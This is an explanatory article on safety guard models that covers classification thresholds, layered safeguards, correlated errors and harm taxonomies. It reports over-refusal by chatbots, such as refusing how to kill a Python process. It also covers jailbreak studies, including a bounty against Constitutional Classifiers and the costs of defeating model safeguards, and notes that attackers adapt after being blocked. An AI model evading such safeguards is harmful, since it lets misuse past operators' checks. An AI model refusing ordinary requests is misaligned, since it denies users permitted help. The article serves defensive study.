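# Safety guard models: what they classify and why their reliability matters

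## What is a safety guard model?

A safety guard model, or guard for short, is an AI classifier that checks what people send to another AI system, such as a chatbot, what that system answers, or both. It returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with the kind of harm it found. It does not chat or carry out tasks. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with the guard maker NVIDIA, describes a guard as "a classifier with one job". Vendors also sell guards as "guardrail models", "safeguards" and "moderation models".

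A safety guard model monitors a language model, which is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A chatbot is a language model set up to hold a conversation. The user's message is called the prompt, and the model's answer is called the response. Because a guarded product contains at least two models, the one that answers the user is called the main model.

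Learning to continue text doesn't stop a model from continuing harmful text. Developers therefore add a training stage called safety alignment, which teaches the main model to decline harmful requests or redirect them. A response that declines a request is called a refusal. Aligned models rarely produce harmful responses, so when the Qwen team at Alibaba needed some as training examples for its guard, it used a base model, which hasn't gone through safety alignment, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Aligned models still produce some harmful responses, so many operators run a guard beside them as another layer of protection.

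### The path of a message

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's guard of that name, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America.

The product first runs an input check on the question. It sends the guard one block of text with four parts: a task (look for unsafe content in the user's messages), a list of harm categories with their rules, the conversation so far, and the format for the verdict. Asking how to buy a tiger breaks none of the rules, so the guard returns "safe" and the main model answers. In the example, the main model suggests stealing one from the zoo. The product then calls the guard for an output check, with the task reworded to cover the chatbot's messages. The guard returns two lines, "unsafe" and a code for the criminal planning category, so the product can withhold an answer that an input check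 alone would have let through.

The current Llama Guard keeps this scheme. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* also tells developers to leave out the response when checking a prompt, but to include the prompt when checking a response. A response often means little without its prompt. For example, "Yes, that should be enough" could answer a question about flour or about poison.

The verdict is a line of text or a number. Ordinary code in the product turns it into an action, which the operator chooses. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the guard vendor Astroware AI, lists the usual options: allow, block, log, route or escalate the message. In the tiger case, the product might show a stock apology, pass the question to a more cautious model, or send the conversation to a human reviewer. It might also deliver the answer and keep a record, which doesn't help this user but lets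 the operator see the problem later.

Not every product runs both checks, and output checks tend to disrupt users more. An input check can run before or alongside the main model, where users hardly notice it. Artificial Analysis points out that an output check may force the product to hold text back until the check finishes, which is awkward for a chatbot that shows its answers as it writes them. Qwen3Guard has a second variant for this situation that scores the response token by token, so the product can cut an answer off partway.

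### How a guard differs from other safeguards

Guards are easily confused with other ways of controlling a chatbot's output. The most common is the system prompt, an instruction that the builder places before the conversation ("you are a banking assistant; do not discuss medicine"). The main model reads it together with everything the user writes, and it works only as far as the model follows it. A guard runs outside the conversation and sends its verdict to the operator's code. This separation is incomplete, because most current guards are themselves language models that take instructions in text. When Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for one of them, it had to include a line telling the guard never to follow instructions inside the message under review.

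A keyword list is cruder than a guard model because it only matches strings, so it treats a novelist, a nurse and a poisoner alike if they type the same word. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the standard objection that the vocabulary of weapons, fraud or self-harm also appears in journalism, legal analysis, defensive security and victim support. A guard can in principle weigh the whole sentence and its context, but it is an open question for every guard whether it does so or has just learned a longer keyword list from its training data.

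A guard is separate from the main model's own refusals, which come from the same network that writes all its other answers. Changing when the main model refuses usually means changing its prompt or retraining it, whereas operators can update, monitor and replace a guard without touching the main model. A refusal also doesn't mean that the guard should flag the response. If a user asks for something harmful and the main model declines, the prompt is harmful but the response is fine. For this reason, when Qwen3Guard checks a response, it adds a line on whether the response was a refusal.

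Some newer systems take their signal from inside the main model as it works. *PGuard* (2026) calls these native guards and distinguishes them from external guards, which are separate models that read the text. "Guard model" normally means an external guard.

### Who runs guards

Model developers run guards on their own products. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the messages that touch on the subject, and a larger guard called Safety Reasoner reviews those messages against a detailed policy. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. When waiting for the verdict would make the product too slow, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background and intervenes afterwards if needed.

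Developers can use guards through cloud services. OpenAI offers one free through its API. NVIDIA's hosted service has a page for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025), and Microsoft lists Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* in its Azure catalogue.

Companies that build on someone else's model use guard models because they cannot retrain the main model, and their rules may be stricter than its maker's. IBM designs Granite Guardian to run alongside any language model, open or proprietary, and suggests using it to catch a customer-service bot's harmful or off-policy answers before anyone sees them. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made teen-safety policies for its open guard model so that developers would not have to turn safety requirements into working rules from scratch (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

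### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A guard can make two kinds of error. It can pass harmful content as safe (a miss, or false negative), or it can mark harmless content as unsafe (a false alarm, or false positive).

The one-word verdict is usually based on a score. Llama Guard's score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first token of its output. The operator chooses a threshold, and anything that scores above it counts as unsafe. Suppose a guard checks 100 messages, 10 of which are harmful. The invented figures below show the arithmetic at two thresholds.

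| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 8 | 9 |
| Harmful but passed (misses) | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless but flagged (false alarms) | 4 | 12 |
| Harmless and passed | 86 | 78 |
| Recall | 8 of 10 = 80% | 9 of 10 = 90% |
| Precision | 8 of 12 = 67% | 9 of 21 = 43% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard catches. Precision is the share of flagged messages that deserve the flag. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

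$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two, so a model can't get a good F1 by flagging everything. Doing that here would give perfect recall but 10% precision, for an F1 of 0.18.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 caught one more harmful message and caused eight more false alarms. Although F1 fell, the change may be worthwhile for a child-safety tool but probably not for a creative-writing app. Artificial Analysis advises operators to favor whichever error does less harm in their product. It reports recall alongside specificity, the share of harmless messages that get through (in the example, 96% before the change and 87% after), because F1 doesn't show which kind of error a guard makes.

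Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a guard's reliability. At the first threshold it is 94%, but a guard that passes everything would score 90%. Harmful content is far rarer in real traffic than in this example. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled prompts to OpenAI's models. Among 10,000 such prompts, a guard that looked only for self-harm and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would raise about 100 false alarms. It could catch at most four real cases, so its precision would be below 4%.

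Qwen3Guard shows the same tradeoff in a real product. It has a middle verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. Operators can count that verdict as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which in effect moves the threshold. On Aegis, a standard set of test prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version scores an F1 of 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, but on OpenAI's moderation set it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The weights are the same in all four results, and the people who labelled the two sets seem to have used different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

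### History: from comment sections to chatbots

Classifiers for harmful text are older than chatbots. According to OODA Loop, YouTube and Facebook were already building their own in 2017, when a team at Google released Perspective API, a tool that any website could use to score comments for toxicity. That June, The New York Times announced that it would use the tool to open most of its articles to comments. By 2021 Perspective handled about 500 million requests a day, and Jigsaw, the Google unit that ran it, reports more than 1,000 partners in *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. Researchers also came to rely on it, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. Perspective's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

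OpenAI brought the idea to language models. On August 10, 2022, Markov, Zhang and colleagues announced the Moderation endpoint in *New and improved content moderation tooling*. This free service checked text for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm. At first it covered only content generated by OpenAI's own models. The accompanying paper gave two commercial reasons for the service. Model providers want assurance that their models stay within policy, and some customers need tighter control for sensitive uses or to protect their brand. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced a later version that builds on GPT-4o and also reads images.

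Llama Guard followed in December 2023 and set the pattern for most guards since. Inan and colleagues criticized existing tools, including Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint, on four grounds. None of the tools separated the risk in what a user asks from the risk in what an AI answers. Each enforced one fixed policy. Developers could use them only through the provider's interface, so they could not retrain them, and the underlying models were small. In response, Meta took a general language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and trained it on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, keeping the rest for testing. The harm categories were included as text in the guard's input, so developers could edit them. Meta also published the weights, so anyone could download the guard and adapt it.

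Other developers soon released open guards too. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists only Llama Guard for 2023, then WildGuard and ShieldGemma for 2024, and Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard for 2025. Training sets also grew, reaching 1.19 million examples for Qwen3Guard.

### The main families in late 2026

The names that recur in comparisons and product catalogues are these, with the current version of each:

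- Llama Guard, from Meta, is at version 4. It has 12 billion parameters, reads text and images together, and came out on April 29, 2025.
- Qwen3Guard, which Qwen (2025) announced on September 23, 2025 as its first guard, comes in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects.
- Granite Guardian, from IBM, is at 4.1, a direct replacement for 3.3. It also flags some problems that have little to do with harm, such as invented facts.
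- Nemotron Content Safety is at 3.5. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) dates the release to June 2, 2026. It accepts text and a single image, takes custom policies, and can reason before it gives a verdict. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) explains the choice of Google's Gemma 3 4B as its base, partly for its small size.
- gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI, dates from October 2025 and comes with 20 or 120 billion parameters. It has no built-in policy: the developer supplies one with each request.
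- ShieldGemma is two products. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* lists the first version, for text, in three sizes up to 27 billion parameters, and the second as a 4-billion-parameter model for images. Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins (2025), in *Safer and Multimodal*, announced the image model in March 2025, so for text the 2024 version is still the current one.

Developers continue to release new guard models, while older versions remain in use. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, presents a 3-billion-parameter guard that takes its policy as a yes-or-no question and returns a score, to which the operator applies a threshold. *UniGuard*, a paper from October 2026, still includes Llama Guard 3 among the widely used guards it tests against, and Meta recommends the smallest model of that generation for phones and other devices with little computing power.

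## Why use a separate filter if the model is already trained to refuse?

Safety alignment makes a chatbot decline most plainly harmful requests. A guard is worth adding only if it catches something the main model lets through or enforces a rule the main model wasn't trained to follow. Developers commonly use both safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from an AI policy institute, lists post-training (the stage that includes safety alignment) and monitoring deployed models among five current practices.

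There are four main arguments for using a separate filter, or guard. An operator can change a guard faster than it can retrain the main model. A company can add a guard to a model it cannot retrain. A guard keeps working when the main model's refusals fail. Finally, a second model may detect harm that the main model misses, though people often assume this without measuring it.

### Changing a guard after release

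A separate guard is usually easier to change after release than the main model. A developer who finds a gap in the main model's refusals can retrain the model, but must check that this hasn't damaged its other answers. A guard's operator can change the threshold for flagging content immediately, and can rewrite a rule the same day if the guard takes its policy as text, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does. Retraining a guard takes longer, but usually needs less compute than retraining the main model because guards tend to be far smaller.

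As *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with smaller classifiers around it to detect risky biology requests, and expected them to flag many legitimate requests too. Flagged requests went to a less capable model instead. Anthropic accepted the false alarms because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and people in other fields could still use Fable 5. If the model's alignment training had been the only safeguard, Anthropic would probably have had to delay the release or train the same excess caution into the model.

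A quickly rewritten rule may flag thousands of harmless messages before anyone notices, so the time needed to update a guard includes retesting it.

### Guarding someone else's model

A company that can't retrain its main model has a reason to add a guard even if the model is well aligned, because the maker's choice of what the model should refuse may not suit the company's product.

Refusal policies also vary widely between suppliers. *RefusalBench*, a test of 19 leading models in May 2026, found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical biology prompts. A company that changes supplier therefore changes its refusal policy too, unless it has its own guard. However, a guard can only make the product stricter. It can't make the new main model answer a nurse's question about overdoses if that model refuses.

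A separate filter seems most needed for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%.

Better alignment may not explain the whole gap, since closed models often reach customers with their makers' filters already in place. In *RefusalBench*, 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, which suggests that they came from the service around the model and not from its weights. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) similarly tests closed models through their makers' own services, but open models without a safety classifier.

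Artificial Analysis chose that set-up to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, and it shows a limit of guards. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the guard, so a developer that publishes its weights can't rely on a filter instead of alignment. Trained refusals are part of the downloaded weights and remain until someone trains them away.

### When the main model's refusals fail

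A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it cost less than $300 to defeat the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. The comparison covers each model's safeguards together, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from filters.

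Refusals can also weaken by accident, without an attacker. When a developer trains an aligned model further, for example on a company's own documents, the training changes the same weights that produce the refusals. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a model's safety behavior depends mostly on its choice of the first few tokens of a response, which may help explain why it is easy to lose. Training the main model doesn't change a separate guard's weights.

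Before turning to filters, researchers at Anthropic tried more alignment training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that they trained a model on jailbreaks that had worked, but what it learned didn't carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

Training a model to refuse more firmly may also have side effects. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, simeon_c (2026) argues that extreme resistance to misuse makes a model behave as if paranoid about anything near a forbidden topic, and that this caused a recent case of misaligned behavior. The evidence is one incident and an analogy with human trauma, so this is a hypothesis at most. If it is right, it favors relying partly on a filter to prevent misuse, because an overcautious filter would cause false alarms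 but couldn't distort the main model's other work.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers study

Sharma and colleagues published the main early test of the filter approach in January 2025. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field.

The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. The chemical-weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote example questions and answers for these categories. The researchers then varied the examples, partly by translating and rephrasing them, and added jailbreak attempts.

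The team used this data to fine-tune two Claude models as classifiers. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the response as the main model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the product stops the response.

Anthropic first tested a prototype against human attackers. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. The most successful participant got six answers at full detail across all attempts. The prototype resisted the attacks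 partly because it refused far too much, blocking about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The team then built a more practical version, using classifiers made from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and a longer list of permitted content, and ran automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. With only the main model's safety training, 86% of the attempts succeeded. With the classifiers, fewer than 5% did, so the filter stopped more than 94% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power required, and the later Constitutional Classifiers++ system added much less.

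No single version passed every test. Human attackers tested the prototype, which refused too much, and the practical version faced only automated attacks. The practical version's false alarms also rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on others.

Sharma and colleagues also separated the effect of alignment from the effect of the classifiers. They replayed a random sample of prompts from the human test against four set-ups:

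| Safeguards in place | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Alignment | about 14% |
| Alignment and input classifier | 2% |
| Alignment and both classifiers | 0.5% |

A 16% success rate is low for a model with no safeguards, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to avoid being blocked. They were trying to beat alignment and the classifiers together, so the sample is a hard test of both. Even so, alignment lowered the success rate by about 2 percentage points, and the classifiers eliminated nearly all the rest.

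In the prototype, both classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. The study is therefore good evidence for using a filter with its own specialized training, but it doesn't test whether a filter based on an unrelated model would do better.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose that the main model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests, and that a guard misses 10% of them. How many get past both depends on whether the two fail on the same requests. If *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses, then

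$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

The term *ab* is the probability that both models miss a request if their errors are independent, meaning the guard is no more likely to miss a request because the main model did. The second term accounts for correlated errors by multiplying the correlation by the standard deviations of the two yes-or-no outcomes, √(a(1−a)) and √(b(1−b)). With both miss rates at 10%, *ab* is 0.01 and the product of the standard deviations is 0.09.

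| Correlation of misses | Calculation | Both miss | Per 1,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01 + 0 × 0.09 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 | 10% | 100 |

If the guard's misses and the main model's misses have a correlation of 0.5, the guard still stops nearly half of the harmful answers the main model lets through. That may be reason enough to use it, but an operator who assumed the misses were independent would expect 10 harmful answers to reach users and get 55.

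The assumption that layers fail independently matters more with each layer added. Five layers that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together in one in ten billion cases if they were independent, but in one in a hundred if they all failed whenever one did. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses similar odds to explain why a high level of safety usually requires several protections, and warns that the benefit depends on how much their failure modes overlap.

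Alotaibi and Ahmed give the same formula with two conditions. First, it describes two layers that judge the same input in parallel. Many products instead run their safeguards in sequence, so one may change the input that the next one receives. Second, the correlation can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. If the main model misses 10% and the guard misses 20%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.67. At that maximum, the guard misses everything the main model misses, so it adds nothing.

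The formula describes an average over some set of requests, so it can understate the risk from an attacker, who can keep searching for requests that both layers miss.

Overlap between the layers' errors, however, reduces false alarms, because either layer can block a harmless message by itself. If each layer wrongly stops 1% of harmless messages, together they stop about 2% when their errors are independent and only 1% when their errors coincide. A second layer that catches different harmful requests may therefore also block different harmless ones. With several layers, false refusals can become very common. In one comparison, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a false refusal rate of 83%, compared with the 60% they had predicted from the layers individually.

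### How often models make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several people write versions independently and using the versions to check one another. Knight and Leveson tested this approach. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve language models and 224 programming problems, in which combining five models by majority vote gained less than half of the reliability that independent errors would have given.

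The broadest comparison of language models' errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models but used knowledge and hiring tests, not safety tests. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar pattern between GPT and Claude models, but its 12 shared wrong answers were too few to rule out chance.

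These figures don't translate directly into the correlation in the formula. A guard chooses between two verdicts, so two guards that are both wrong about a message always give the same wrong answer. An operator needs to know how often both are wrong about the same message.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for the actions of AI agents rather than for chat. Four language models judged 1,119 actions that an agent might take on a computer, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases. Both missed it in 5.2%, which the formula converts to a correlation of about 0.43. The four judges came from two companies, and the errors of every pair were significantly correlated.

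A safeguard's accuracy on its own is evidently a poor guide to what it adds to other safeguards. Yang also tested a much cruder safeguard, a set of 174 text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% of the harmful actions on its own but worked better as a second layer. Paired with one of the judges, the rules left only 1.3% uncaught, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Adding more rules lowered the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A short blocklist that missed 86% of harmful actions on its own still caught a few that the judges had let through.

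Yang's test doesn't show that operators should replace guards with keyword lists, because it had no attacker, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The rules also missed 53% on the one set of actions they weren't written for. Part of the judges' overlap may also come from cases that are hard for any judge. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of it to difficulty, depending on the method.

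Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on an older, weakly aligned chatbot, using attackers who adapt to each safeguard. Under one kind of automated attack, a separate 8-billion-parameter guard model cut the success rate from 74% to 3%. Of the other six safeguards, most of which work through the main model itself, one lowered the rate to 65% and five made no measurable difference. This result favors a separate model, but the guard let through 19% under a second kind of attack, so its effectiveness depended heavily on the method used.

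The attempt to measure how much the safeguards' failures overlap was inconclusive. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered with or without a safeguard, so even two runs of the same attack on the unguarded chatbot succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above or below that.

### The case for asking the main model

Guards are usually much smaller than the models they check, so they may lack the knowledge needed to recognize some harmful conversations. For example, a small guard may pass a question about a laboratory procedure because it can't identify what the procedure is for. Sharma and colleagues found that their larger classifiers were more robust. By this argument, the main model is the best available classifier, because it has already processed the whole conversation and has enough knowledge to respond.

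*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built on that principle. After each response, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how high a priority it is for human review, whether Claude refused, and why it made that assessment. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

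The 78% measures agreement with another AI classifier, so harm that both miss doesn't lower the score. Because harmful conversations are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. That is tolerable for a system that ranks cases for review, but much less so for one that blocks users.

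The method needs little extra computing power because the model already has the processed conversation in memory and only has to read a short instruction and write a few tokens. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the extra computing power at under 2%, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers. It also reports that, in a test of four model sizes, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, at the same 1% false-positive rate. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the model caught almost as many of those cases as before. A small guard would probably do worse at this because it has less general knowledge.

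Self-assessment has also found misuse that separate filters missed. Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale cases that other methods hadn't identified. According to 凤凰网, one check found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

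The objection to self-assessment is that it gives up independence. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small guard is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. In self-assessment, the model that has just cooperated must judge the conversation that persuaded it. This works only if the new instruction overcomes that persuasion.

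When Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, 凤凰网 reports. Shared blind spots may be part of the reason. Another reason, according to the report, is that attackers can see which attempts were blocked, adjust, and try again. This would affect any filter. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background. Each night the system groups the flags by organization, and accounts with repeated high-priority flags go to the safety team. This can catch a persistent abuser but doesn't stop the first harmful answer.

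Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's separate filters as prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models, so they probably share some of the main model's blind spots. But they differ from the main model in training and instructions, and in some cases in size, and a classifier that reads only the response isn't directly exposed to the user's attempts at persuasion.

The formula shows why a weaker but more independent judge can be the better addition. Suppose a main model misses 10% of harmful requests. Its self-assessment also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.8 with the main model's. A small guard misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.1. The main model and its self-assessment would together miss 8.2%, while the main model and the guard would miss 4.4%. These correlations are invented, and a self-assessment with a correlation of 0.3 would beat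 the same guard. An operator choosing between them has to measure the combined system's misses, because they depend on more than each judge's accuracy.

Anthropic uses self-assessment as an extra layer alongside its other classifiers. But as O'Shei notes, a company that relies entirely on its provider's self-assessment has no independent check for its own compliance team, and would still need a safeguard that it controls.

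## What does a guard model classify?

"Unsafe" can mean that the user asked for something harmful or that the main model wrote something harmful. What counts as harmful depends on the guard's taxonomy, its list of harm categories.

### Three separate judgements

*WildGuard* (Han, Rao et al., 2024) splits the task into three yes-or-no questions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The paper's guard model, also named WildGuard, reads the prompt and response together and answers all three.

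Checking for refusal as well as harm helps a developer find out how often the main model refuses reasonable requests. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A helpful answer is harmless, but so is a refusal that mistakes the question for one about violence, so a guard that checks only for harm passes both.

Han and colleagues tested how well a guard's harm verdicts can be used to detect refusals. On 449 responses, they counted each response a guard labeled safe as a refusal and each one it labeled unsafe as an answer. Llama Guard 2 detected refusals with an F1 of 64.1 out of 100, below a simple list of refusal phrases (71.0) and far below WildGuard (92.8). Its score rose to 85.0 when the test included only harmful prompts.

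The table below applies the three questions to eight exchanges. The shoplifting case comes from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, and the leadership case from IBM's paper *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024). The network and chemical cases come from *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a safety test for chatbots that look up documents. The last case is invented, and the rest are from Han and colleagues.

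| The user asks | The main model | Prompt harmful? | Response harmful? | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a Python process | Explains how to stop the program | No | No | No |
| How to "cut through the noise" to find the truth | Declines, taking this for a way around security | No | No | Yes |
| How to shoplift | Declines | Yes | No | Yes |
| How to intercept network traffic | Warns that this is illegal, then explains how to protect a network | Yes | No | Disputed |
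| What makes a good leader | Says one ethnic group suits leadership and another suits support roles | No | Yes | No |
| For a text implying that all Japanese people are workaholics | Writes it, in admiring terms | Yes | Yes | No |
| How to disperse a chemical agent | Says its documents lack the answer, then gives steps anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
| For two harmful things at once | Declines one and supplies the other | Yes | Yes | Yes |

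As in the tiger example, only an output check can catch the leadership answer.

The refusal column depends on how refusal is defined. Han and colleagues count a response that redirects the user as a refusal, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser found many responses like the network one, which they labelled as neither harmful nor a refusal. In WildGuard's scheme, a response that declines and then complies counts as compliance, but one that declines only some of the requested tasks counts as a refusal. A product that delivered every refusal unchecked would therefore deliver the harmful half of the last answer. A disclaimer doesn't make a harmful answer safe. Padhi and colleagues label instructions for a prank as harmful even though the instructions end by advising against it. Such wording can mislead guards, as a later section explains.

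The annotators of WildGuard's test set agreed more about refusals than about harm. Three people labelled each item, and Han and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses.

"Harmful prompt" has no settled meaning. WildGuard checks for malicious intent, whereas Qwen3Guard's policy also covers questions that merely raise a potentially harmful topic. Meta words every Llama Guard category as something AI models "should not create", so the guard has to infer what content the user wants before it can judge a prompt. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that test sets are less consistent with each other in how they label prompts than in how they label responses. It suggests that some test set makers accept borderline prompts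 because they expect the main model to answer safely, while others want to block anything risky before it reaches the main model.

Labelling methods can also blur the distinction between prompt and response. For NVIDIA's dataset, described in *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), annotators gave each conversation a single label, which was also used for its prompt. If that label was unsafe, three language models labelled the response separately, because it might be a refusal. The harmless leadership question would therefore probably be labelled unsafe because of the answer it received. NVIDIA later reported that safe inputs with unsafe responses were uncommon in the human-labelled data for its text-and-image guard, so it generated more synthetic examples of them.

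### Four taxonomies side by side

Llama Guard began with six categories, according to *Opir* (2026), and now has 14, based on a hazard list from the industry consortium MLCommons. NVIDIA's list has 12 core categories. When none of these fitted, annotators could choose "Other" and describe the problem in their own words, and Ghosh and colleagues sorted these descriptions into nine finer categories. "Needs Caution", for ambiguous content, brings the total to 22. One version of the list on NVIDIA's hosted service also keeps "Other", for a total of 23.

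WildGuard has 13 categories, but they only organize its training and test data. Its output doesn't include a category. Qwen3Guard has nine categories, including one for jailbreaks that applies only to prompts. The table groups the categories by subject.

| Subject | Llama Guard (14) | NVIDIA (22 or 23) | WildGuard (13) | Qwen3Guard (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Violent crimes | Violence; threat | Violence and physical harm | Violent |
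| Weapons | Indiscriminate weapons; illegal firearms under non-violent crimes | Guns and illegal weapons | No separate category | Under violent |
| Hacking | Under non-violent crimes; code interpreter abuse | Malware | Cyberattacks | Under non-violent illegal acts |
| Other crime | Non-violent crimes | Criminal planning; controlled substances; fraud; illegal activity | Fraud and illegal activities | Non-violent illegal acts |
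| Sex | Sex crimes; child exploitation; sexual content | Sexual; sexual (minor) | Sexual content | Sexual content or acts |
| Hate and insults | Hate | Hate; harassment; profanity | Stereotypes; toxic language and hate speech | Under unethical acts |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Mental health and over-reliance crisis | Suicide and self-harm |
| Privacy and copyright | Privacy; intellectual property | Personal data; copyright | Organizations' data; individuals' data; copyright | Personal data; copyright |
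| False information | Defamation; elections | Misinformation; manipulation | Misleading information; material harm from misinformation | Politically sensitive topics |
| Professional advice | Specialized advice | Unauthorized advice | No category | No category |
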